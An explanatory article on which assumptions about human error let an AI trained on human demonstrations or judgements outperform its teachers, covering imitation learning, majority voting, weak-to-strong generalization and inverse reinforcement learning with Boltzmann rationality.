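# Which assumptions about human competence let an AI exceed its human teachers

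## What does it mean for an AI to exceed the people it learned from?

Most AI systems in wide use learn from people. Developers train language models on text that people wrote, then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. Chess programs can learn from records of human games, and driving software from recordings of human drivers. Researchers in machine learning and AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) ask whether such a system can become better than its teachers, and what would have to be true of the teachers for that to happen. A teacher here is whoever supplies the behaviour, verdicts or labels that train the AI. Teachers are usually people, but in some experiments a smaller AI model stands in for them.

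### How people's behaviour and judgements train an AI

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In an example from Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, the situations are a car's possible locations and orientations, and the actions are its control signals. A policy might give braking a probability of 0.99 when a wall is two metres ahead.

A reward function gives a numerical score to states, actions or outputs. For a simulated walking robot, it might add points for distance covered and subtract points for a fall. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the reward function scores what happened, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many thousands of rounds, a robot that flailed at first may be able to walk.

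A program can compute the score for some tasks, as a test suite does for code, but for many others nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People then have to supply the missing information, which they can do by demonstrating the task or by judging attempts at it.

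A demonstration is a recorded example of a teacher doing the task, such as a log of an expert driver's signals while parking. An AI can copy demonstrations directly (imitation learning) or infer a reward function that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). A comparison is a teacher's statement that one piece of behaviour or output is better than another. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. Their algorithm fitted a reward function to the answers while it trained a policy to score well on that function. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright. Developers now apply the same method to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

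The teachers in the backflip experiment only had to recognise a backflip, not steer the robot through one. So the robot already did something that its teachers may well have been unable to demonstrate, although they could judge everything it did.

### Better than the average, better than the best, as good as correct supervision

"Exceed" has at least three meanings, and a system can satisfy one without the others. Suppose three doctors read the same set of X-rays and get 50%, 60% and 70% of them right. A model that learns from their readings and scores 65% has beaten the average doctor. To beat the best doctor, it needs more than 70%. A third standard is the score the same model would have reached if trained on correct diagnoses. If that score is 90%, a model that gets 75% beats every doctor but falls well short of what it could have learned to do.

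Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, adopted the standard of beating the best teacher. Write *R* for average reward on a test, *f*₁ to *f*ₖ for the policies of *k* teachers, and *f̂* for the policy that the model learns. Transcendence, in their term, means that

*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ).

They then proved that exact imitation cannot achieve it under some simple assumptions: all the teachers face the same kinds of input, a teacher picked at random labels each example, and the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. The usual training objective rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, and the best possible match is the plain average of the teachers' policies. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the model's reward is the average of the teachers' rewards,

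*R*(*f̂*) = (*R*(*f*₁) + … + *R*(*f*ₖ)) / *k*,

and an average is never larger than its largest term. A perfect imitator of the three doctors scores 60%. It does not even beat the average doctor; it equals the average doctor. Any improvement has to come from a departure from exact imitation, or from a situation in which the assumptions fail.

The comparison with correct supervision comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI in which small models played the part of the human teacher. The procedure has three steps:

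1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling performance, a stand-in for everything the large model could do at the task.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

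PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the weak teacher gets 60% right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, then PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20 = 0.6. PGR would be 1 if the student reached the ceiling, and 0 if it copied all its teacher's answers, including the errors, and so scored 60%. Later work has kept the measure. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and the same formula.

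PGR depends on both the student and the ceiling. If the large model could have reached 100% with correct labels, the same rise from 60% to 72% would give a PGR of only 0.3. The measure also needs correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score all the models' answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have such labels for tasks that people cannot evaluate, the tasks that motivated the research. Experimenters therefore use tasks with known answers and hope that the results also apply to tasks people cannot evaluate.

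### Why a perfect model of people is not enough

Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip work, made a more general argument about imitation in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He started from a natural plan for a helpful AI, in which the AI observes what a user says and does, infers what the user wants, and acts to bring it about.

If an AI only has to match an expert, progress is easy to measure, because the better it predicts the expert's actions, the better it can stand in for the expert. A perfect predictor does whatever the expert would have done, including making the same mistakes. Better prediction can therefore bring the AI, as Christiano puts it, "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

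To do better than the expert, the AI must sometimes act differently from the expert, but most ways of acting differently are worse. The AI therefore needs an error model, which is an assumption about how what people do or say departs from what they want or from what is true. The error model determines which parts of the expert's behaviour the AI discards as mistakes and which it keeps as evidence of the expert's goals. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

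The AI cannot learn the error model just by choosing whichever version predicts people best, because different explanations can predict the same behaviour. A chess novice who leaves the queen undefended may want to win and have overlooked the threat, or may want to lose the queen and be doing so competently. Both accounts predict the same move, but an AI that accepted the first would protect the queen, while one that accepted the second would give it away sooner. With limited data, the wrong account can even predict better. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An AI that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. An AI that has understood the goal but has a small detail of the plan wrong may do worse.

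Even a complete record of what a person would do doesn't mark which actions are mistakes, so more data would not solve this problem. Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" assumes unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano judged that this problem "remains wide open", even though it is far easier than anything a real system would face.

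The complete table of a person's behavior can help show what they want, but only with an added assumption about people. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person has full knowledge will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. The table, however, also lists what the person does after learning that the café is closed. If they then stay at home, the trip was probably for the drink. This inference assumes that people act closer to their goals when they know more, which the table itself does not establish.

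A simple assumption of this kind can be good enough in narrow domains. Christiano's example is driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and their mistakes look like noise. He doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. He also didn't expect psychology to supply a list of human errors that an engineer could correct for. In his account, human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, with no underlying rational agent, and he thought that fully describing human imperfection would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue on their behalf.

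The café example suggests a reply to this pessimism. Researchers could give people more information about the outcomes of their choices and more time to deliberate, record how their choices change, and have the AI extrapolate to what they would choose with unlimited information and time. This would remove errors caused by overlooked facts and hasty arithmetic without anyone having to list them. The AI also might not need a complete account of human values if a short description of a few human limitations covered the decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic.

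This seems a real alternative to a full list of errors, but it still relies on an assumption about human competence, that information and reflection move people towards better judgements. Some people, given more time, only find better arguments for what they already believed, and the extrapolation would preserve their errors. Nobody can observe the endpoint to check it.

Christiano wrote about inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher writes the error model down as a formula, but the argument doesn't require a written formula. A system that takes the majority answer from many people also has an error model, although it is easier to overlook. The model is that most people are right or that their mistakes differ.

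### Random and systematic error

The damage from human mistakes depends more on whether they cancel out than on how many there are. In its standard vocabulary for measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology defines systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats a measurement. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably, and users of the term generally assume that this component averages to zero.

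Suppose that 100 people guess the weight of a 500 kg ox. Each guess is the true weight plus a shared bias *b* and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 50 kg. The average guess is then 500 + *b*, give or take 50/√100 = 5 kg. If *b* is zero, the average is far more accurate than a typical guess. If people share a tendency to overestimate large animals by 20 kg, the average will be near 520 kg. With 10,000 people, the random error in the average shrinks to about half a kilogram, but the 20 kg bias remains.

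The same habit can cause a systematic error in one setting and a random one in another. A carpenter who always reads the tape a few millimetres long cannot remove the error by measuring again. But if a hundred carpenters each have a different habit, some reading long and some short, averaging their measurements will largely cancel the errors. Whether averaging helps an AI therefore depends on whether the mistakes are independent across whatever it averages over. People's mistakes often are not independent. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that non-experts tend to share misconceptions about a subject, so a majority vote among them can fail.

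Many models of human error allow only for random mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person comparing two clips chooses at random 10% of the time, so in their model the probability of picking the better clip never exceeds 95%, however much better it is. This assumption fits a rater who gets distracted or presses the wrong key, but not a hundred raters who all mistake some other tumble for a backflip. Those raters would agree with one another, and the fitted reward function would favour the tumble.

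Inverse reinforcement learning relies on similar simplifications, most commonly that people act optimally or that they are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that their chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* warns that people's preferences relate to their behaviour in much more complex ways, and that this mismatch may cause systematic errors in what the AI infers.

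In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which is equally tedious every day, or relax, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly with each day of delay. If she were rational, she would write the paper on the first day or not at all. Instead, she cares about the paper but puts it off until the ninth day. Steinhardt and Evans gave her choices to an algorithm that modelled her behaviour as rational plus random noise. One idle day could be noise, but a run of them fits indifference better, and after six days the algorithm assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the algorithm attributed all her choices to heavy noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started.

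Another version of the model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs so much weight that starting tomorrow always looks better than starting today. It never assigned a high probability to Alice being indifferent. Both versions used the same nine choices and differed only in the mistakes they allowed her to make.

Every method for getting an AI to exceed its human teachers assumes, openly or not, that people are right about some things, and lets them be wrong about others. For each method, we should therefore ask what people must get right and which errors they can make.

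## Can an imitator do better than everyone it imitates?

An exact imitator scores the average of its teachers, as Zhang and colleagues proved, so it never beats the best of them. But a trained model gives a probability for every possible next word or chess move, and whoever runs it decides how to choose among them. Choosing at random in proportion to these probabilities reproduces the teachers, mistakes included, while always taking the most probable answer can sometimes beat them all.

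Suppose a question has three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and Y is right. Ann says X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. Ben says Z 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. A model that imitates them equally gives X a probability of 30%, Y 40% and Z 30%. If it picks answers at random with those probabilities, it is right 40% of the time, just like Ann and Ben, but if it always gives its most probable answer, Y, it is right every time.

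### Low temperature as a majority vote

A setting called temperature, written τ, moves a model between these two ways of answering. The usual procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. In the example, τ = 0.5 raises Y from 40% to 47%, and τ = 0.1 raises it to 90%. As τ approaches zero, the model gives only its most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues, whose proofs use a slightly different formula with the same limit, showed that a model can beat its best teacher at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat that teacher.

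They describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the teachers, though each teacher can split their vote between answers. If Ann and Ben each voted only for their favourite answer, X and Z would tie and Y would get nothing. Y wins because both of them give it some weight, while their mistaken votes are divided between X and Z.

An imitator can outperform its teacher even when it has only one. Suppose a chess player with ten legal moves picks one at random 90% of the time and plays the best move otherwise. The best move then has a probability of 10% + 9% = 19%, and every other move has 9%. At low temperature, an imitator always plays the best move, although its teacher does so less than one time in five. The proof relies on the player's mistakes being spread evenly over the moves. This is a cruder assumption than Boltzmann rationality, under which serious mistakes are rarer than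 minor ones. If the player instead made the same mistake 81% of the time, the low-temperature imitator would make it every time.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that an imitator can outperform specialists who each know one area and guess elsewhere. Suppose three radiologists choose among four diagnoses. One is perfect on chests, one on hands and one on teeth, and each guesses at random outside their own field. On a test divided equally among the three fields, each scores 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 50%. For a chest X-ray, the average probability they give the right diagnosis is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 50%, against 17% for each wrong one. An imitator that picks the most probable answer is therefore right on every X-ray. It doesn't have to know who the chest specialist is, because the other two doctors' guesses are spread evenly across the four diagnoses. If those two doctors both mistook the same harmless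 shadow for a tumour, they would outweigh the specialist by two to one.

### The Condorcet calculation

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much a vote can add to the accuracy of its voters. He assumed two options, one of them correct, and voters who are each right with the same probability *p*, independently of one another. For eleven voters, the chance of a correct majority is the chance that at least six are right:

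P(majority right) = Σ C(11, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of eleven. At *p* = 0.6 the sum is about 0.75, and at *p* = 0.45 it is about 0.37.

| Independent voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
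| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters have. *Epistemic Democracy* analyses plurality voting among more than two options, where the right answer can win even if fewer than half the voters choose it. If 40% of a large crowd choose the right answer and the rest divide equally among three wrong ones, the right answer wins by 40% to 20%. An imitator with unlimited data is like a crowd of unlimited size, since it learns the exact share of each answer. Whichever answer has even a small lead then wins, whether it is right or wrong.

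### Chess players capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from the chess site Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%, with a draw counting as half a win. The training data presented each game as a string of text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

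At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The gain came largely from a few positions. In games by the 1000 model, the lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

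The 1500 model did not surpass its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player who does the same. Better players might share gaps in their understanding, and a vote would keep those gaps. To support this, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. The evidence is thin: it comes from three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. A limit on what such a small model can learn might also explain the 1500 model's result.

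Other chess imitators also lose their advantage as the players they copy get stronger. Maia is a family of networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in one narrow rating band. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version for players rated around 1100 had reached a Lichess rating of 1487 in blitz, a fast form of chess. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest Maia models seem to beat the players they copy, while the model of players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than those players in all but the fastest games. They add that pure imitators in Go have not got past a middling expert level, even when trained on games by top experts and masters.

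Shared mistakes may not be the only reason for this. Strong players look several moves ahead, and a network that picks a move in one step may be unable to reproduce the moves they find. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), from a separate group, describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million human games. When told to play like someone rated 2500 and always choose its most probable move, Allie performed at about 2260 against opponents rated 2500. With a search that looked ahead from each position, it performed at about 2530. The search relied on Allie's own predictions of who would win, learned from the results of human games. So the human data contained enough information for grandmaster-level play, but copying the moves alone did not reach that level. The theorems on low temperature assume a perfect imitator, and this seems to be the first of their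 assumptions to fail when the players being imitated are strong.

### Choosing the right specialist

A vote doesn't account for how often each person writes about a subject. Abreu and colleagues distinguish skill denoising, in which mistakes average out, from skill selection, in which a model learns mostly from the people who know a given subject. Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. The proof that exact imitation cannot beat the best teacher doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every teacher is equally likely to answer every question, and real authors write about some subjects more than others.

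If a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds. A model that copies their text exactly will score (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 84% if each writes 90% of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest. The model's score drops to 60% if each writes half the text on both subjects, and to 36% if each writes 90% of the text about the other's field.

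For two teachers *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues give a condition that must hold if plain imitation is to beat both:

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0.

Here *r* is a teacher's expected reward on a question, *g* is the probability that the answer in the data comes from that teacher, and E is the average over test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question must tend to be the one who answers it.

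They tested both routes on about 25,000 fictional entities and 54,500 facts about them, such as where someone died or who governs a place. Because the entities were invented, a language model could not have already learned the facts. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs, and when an expert did not know a fact, it gave a false one of the same type, such as the wrong country.

In the denoising experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, and the model trained on their writing answered over 80% of queries correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. Individual experts were usually wrong, but their false answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the true answer still tended to be the most common.

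In the selection experiment, experts had different areas of knowledge and could be more or less inclined to keep to them. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues offer selection as the remedy for misconceptions that many non-experts share. But their simulated experts' false beliefs seem to have been random, so the experiment did not test whether a model would learn the right answer from a few specialists when many non-experts gave the same wrong one. For that, the specialists would have to write the right answer more often than the non-experts wrote the wrong one, or the model would need some other clue to who was writing.

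Designers can also supply such clues. Allie, for example, received both players' ratings with every training game. In robotics, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) compares its own method with earlier ones, including one that shifts the robot's policy towards the most common action and another that estimates which parts of the demonstrations show expertise and gives them more weight.

Voting and selection can both work despite a great deal of human ignorance. Voting requires the right answer to be the most common one, and selection requires data that shows who knows what, either through how much people write about a subject or through some sign of their skill.

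### Combining what different people know

A model might also answer a question that none of its teachers could. One person may know who wrote a film's screenplay, and another may know which award that writer won. Neither can name the award won by the film's screenwriter, but someone who had read what both had written could. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization."

A language model with a billion parameters was trained on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. On two-step questions that combined two experts' areas, it scored 34%. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model first wrote down the intermediate step, such as the screenwriter's name, it scored over 60%.

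The model had near-perfect accuracy on the single facts, so its difficulty was in combining them. In a simplified analysis, Abreu and colleagues show that a learner which prefers the simplest explanation will combine facts once memorising the two-step examples takes more storage than memorising the single facts plus a rule for joining them. This experiment had more two-step examples than single facts, yet the trained model combined facts only some of the time. Its teachers also made no errors here. If each single fact were right 90% of the time, independently, a two-step answer would be right only about 81% of the time, even with flawless reasoning.

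All these routes rearrange or filter what people already put into the data. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not, and Abreu and colleagues exclude "skill discovery" from their taxonomy.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, which real people seldom do. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not make their errors independent. The voters may have heard the same misleading witness or learned the same faulty method.

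Suppose that people are right 70% of the time on ordinary questions and 20% of the time on trick questions, and that one question in five is a trick. Each person is then right 60% of the time overall, as in the first Condorcet example. The majority vote of eleven people is right 74% of the time, nearly as often as in that example. But as more people vote, accuracy levels off at 80%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on ordinary questions and wrong on trick questions.

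Correlated errors that never push people below an even chance do less harm, since the majority still becomes reliable, only more slowly. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the slowdown. If the correlation between voters is γ, then *n* of them are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

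A majority can be wrong even when everyone reasons well. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is large and famous, and many people know little else that bears on the question. In the paper's model, 80% of people might receive a hint towards "yes" if the true answer were yes, and 70% might receive it if the answer were no. Someone who starts undecided and gets the hint should believe "yes" with a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%. When the true answer is no, 70% of people therefore vote yes, and a larger crowd makes the wrong result more certain.

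McCoy and Prelec's remedy is to also ask people how they expect others to vote. In this example, people on average expect about 75% to say yes, whichever hint they received. Only 70% do, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it. The rule works because people have some idea of how many would say yes in either case. Ordinary training data seldom includes such predictions, so an imitator trained only on these votes would say yes. One trained on encyclopedias would probably say no, because the people who write about state capitals mostly know which city it is.

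## How can an AI infer a goal from people who pursue it imperfectly?

An imitator that always gives the most common answer is wrong wherever most people are wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to do better than the teacher. The AI infers what people are trying to achieve, then looks for the best way to achieve it. A commuter may know only two or three routes to work, but an AI that has learned how much drivers mind traffic, hills and left turns can search the whole road network and find a route that none of them has tried. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

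The first algorithms, from 2000 onwards, looked for a reward function under which the demonstrations were optimal. Real behaviour seldom fits such a function. If a driver takes different routes on Monday and Tuesday under the same conditions, both can be optimal only if the driver is indifferent between them. A reward of zero for everything would also fit, but it would make any behaviour optimal. To learn anything useful, the AI needs a model in which people tend to choose better options but don't always do so.

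### The Boltzmann formula

Boltzmann rationality is the usual choice. The probability that a person picks option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(β*R*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*b*)), summed over all the options *b*,

where *R* is the reward and β, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow it. With two options, only the difference in reward matters:

| Difference in reward | Better option chosen, β = 0 | Better option chosen, β = 1 | Better option chosen, β = 5 |
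|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. The inverse, 1/β, works like the temperature of a language model.

For a whole sequence of actions, such as a drive across town, the formula uses the total reward along the way:

P(path) ∝ exp(β Σ γᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)).

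Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the situation and the action at step *t*, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight.

The formula has several origins. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total. Setting the strength to exp(β*R*) gives the Boltzmann formula.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives the version for paths from a different argument. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the drivers' trips. They chose the one with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads probability most evenly, because any other would add preferences that the averages don't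 support. That distribution has the exponential form above, with β absorbed into the reward. This argument is about how to avoid reading too much into data, and it doesn't show that people choose this way.

The AI's inference also depends on whether it applies the formula to whole paths or to each turn. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good paths from A to B, one of which splits off at the first junction while the other two separate later. The formula gives each path a probability of one third when applied to whole paths, but when applied turn by turn it gives 50% to the path that splits off first and 25% to each of the others. If a driver took all three equally often, an AI using the turn-by-turn version would wrongly conclude that the driver disliked the path that splits off first.

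They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. The overlap was 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 77.3% for the turn-by-turn version. These figures measure how well the model describes the drivers, not whether its routes would have been better for passengers.

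### Two routes to work

Suppose someone drives to work along the river 73% of the time and through the town centre 27% of the time. Rearranging the Boltzmann formula gives

β(*R*(river) − *R*(town)) = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

If β is 1, the river route's reward is 1 higher than the town route's. With the town route's reward set to 0, the driver gets an average reward of 0.73 per morning. An AI that optimises the inferred reward takes the river route every morning and gets 1, so it does better than the driver even though it learned only from the driver's choices.

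The AI doesn't need the right value of β to infer that the driver prefers the river route. If β were 2, the difference would be 0.5, still in that route's favor. But β would matter if the river route had a toll that the AI knew reduced the route's value to the driver by 0.7. The route would be worth the toll if β were 1, but not if β were 2.

Suppose instead that the river road opened only last year. It is still better by the same amount, but the driver took the town route for ten years and, out of habit, still takes it on 73% of mornings. The same calculation gives ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1, so the AI infers that the town route is better and takes it every day. The AI scores 0, while the driver averages 0.27 by sometimes remembering the new road. More data makes the AI more confident in the wrong goal, as the standard error of the estimate falls from about 0.23 after 100 mornings to about 0.02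 after 10,000.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a general weakness of fitting rewards to behaviour by likelihood, which tends to give frequent actions high rewards even when they are not optimal. It also constructs cases in which a maximum-entropy method stays wrong by a fixed amount, even when the data would let the paper's own method come arbitrarily close to a correct answer. The paper's method replaces the noise model with a stated limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour, so somebody has to know that limit.

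The 27% may not have been mistakes. Economists use the same formula for people who always choose the best option but have reasons that an observer cannot see. The driver in the original example may have a parcel to collect in town on some mornings. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden reasons follow a particular distribution, called extreme value, the driver's choices match the Boltzmann formula exactly. The driver's average reward, including the parcels, is then ln(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 1.31, while an AI that takes the river route every day earns only 1.

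The same record of trips is therefore consistent with the AI beating the driver by 0.27 or falling short by 0.31. The AI does better if the driver's departures from the usual route were errors and worse if they weren't, but we can't tell which from the 73:27 split alone.

### What the formula assumes about people

Using the formula to exceed a teacher first requires assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. They can be wrong 27% or even 49% of the time, but if they are wrong 51% of the time, the inferred goal will favor the worse options.

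Under the formula, people also make large mistakes less often than small ones. With β = 1, they pick the worse of two options 27% of the time when its reward is lower by 1, and 5% of the time when its reward is lower by 3. But real people can be more careful with small decisions than with large ones. Imagine a shopper who picks the better of two detergents 90% of the time but, finding mortgages confusing, picks the better of two mortgages only 55% of the time. An AI that assumed β = 1 would infer reward differences of 2.2 and 0.2, and conclude that the detergent matters eleven times as much as the mortgage. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes letting β vary with the situation. This could in principle handle the shopper's case, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments.

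A third assumption is that errors are independent over time. The model treats a hundred mornings on the town route as a hundred separate pieces of evidence about what the driver wants, even though they may all result from one habit. Rawat and Rust call the equivalent assumption in economics restrictive and say researchers adopt it to keep the computation manageable.

Finally, the person has to know the options and what will follow from them. The traveller who walks to a closed café lacks this knowledge, and people at the top of their profession may lack it too. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, whose goal is clearly to win the game. The players' choices of where to serve were not optimal, which the researchers attributed to distorted beliefs about their chances. An AI that assumed those beliefs were accurate would have to explain the serves differently, perhaps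 by concluding that the players enjoyed serving to one side.

### When someone repeats the same mistake

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) challenges the assumption that a person's errors are independent. In its example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C. The AI knows that the person wants to get to the office and that B is the shortest route. After the person takes A four days in a row, the standard model still predicts B for day five with high confidence.

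This follows from the formula for paths. Laidlaw and Dragan show that, once the reward is fixed, the probability of the next action depends only on the current situation:

P(*a*ₜ | everything so far) = P(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

The equation doesn't include earlier choices, so it treats each morning on route A as a new random error, and having taken the route before doesn't make taking it again more likely.

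Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is to suppose that a person chooses a whole policy rather than one path at a time. The probability of policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(β*J*(π)),

where *J*(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Good policies start out more probable than bad ones, and each observed action then raises the probability of the policies that would have produced it.

If routes A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and β is 1, the standard model gives A a probability of 24% every morning, whatever has happened before. Suppose the other model has three possible policies, each of which takes a favourite route nine days in ten and splits the remaining days equally between the other two. If *J* is the average reward per day, the policy that favours A has a starting probability of 27%, and the chance of seeing A on the first morning is 28%. The predicted chance of A the next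 day rises to 79% after one morning on A and 90% after four, because the model has learned the person's habit while the rewards have stayed the same.

Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes in the current situation and a string of random numbers and gives the probability of each action. Each string produces a different policy. The training rewarded both high returns and variety among the policies. It required only the reward function and a simulation of the task, not recordings of people.

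### Predicting players in Overcooked

The main test used Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues had built a simple version of the game to show that AI players trained to expect an optimal partner, or one like themselves, can fail to coordinate with people. Laidlaw and Dragan took recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens, in games of about three minutes (1,200 time steps), and had several models predict each player's next action.

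One model learned to imitate people from a separate set of human games, and another assumed that people play optimally. A third was the standard Boltzmann model, with 1/β set to 0.1, the highest level of randomness at which the simulated players still earned more than a negligible reward. For the policy distribution, Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a network on those games to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones.

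In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann model and the model of optimal play were no more accurate than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted people nearly as well as the imitator did, although it used no data from earlier human games. Across the kitchens, Laidlaw and Dragan found players who repeated the same poor move when they returned to the same situation. The policy distribution adapted, while the standard model kept predicting a move that the player never made.

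The standard model's chance-level result seems to reflect people's pauses as well as their bad habits. Most of the actions in the recordings were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing for that time step, so a model could score well just by predicting that people would stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, the standard model's predictions improved, though they remained worse than those of the imitator and the policy distribution. A model that used the same method of updating but had no information about the reward also scored well at first but poorly once the pauses were removed, so knowing the goal does help to predict what people will do.

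Laidlaw and Dragan then trained AI partners to play alongside each kind of simulated person, and tested them with a network that imitated human players from held-back recordings. Partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the standard model. Surprisingly, giving them a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference. They may have gained more from practising with a wide range of imperfect players than from adapting to the one they were playing with.

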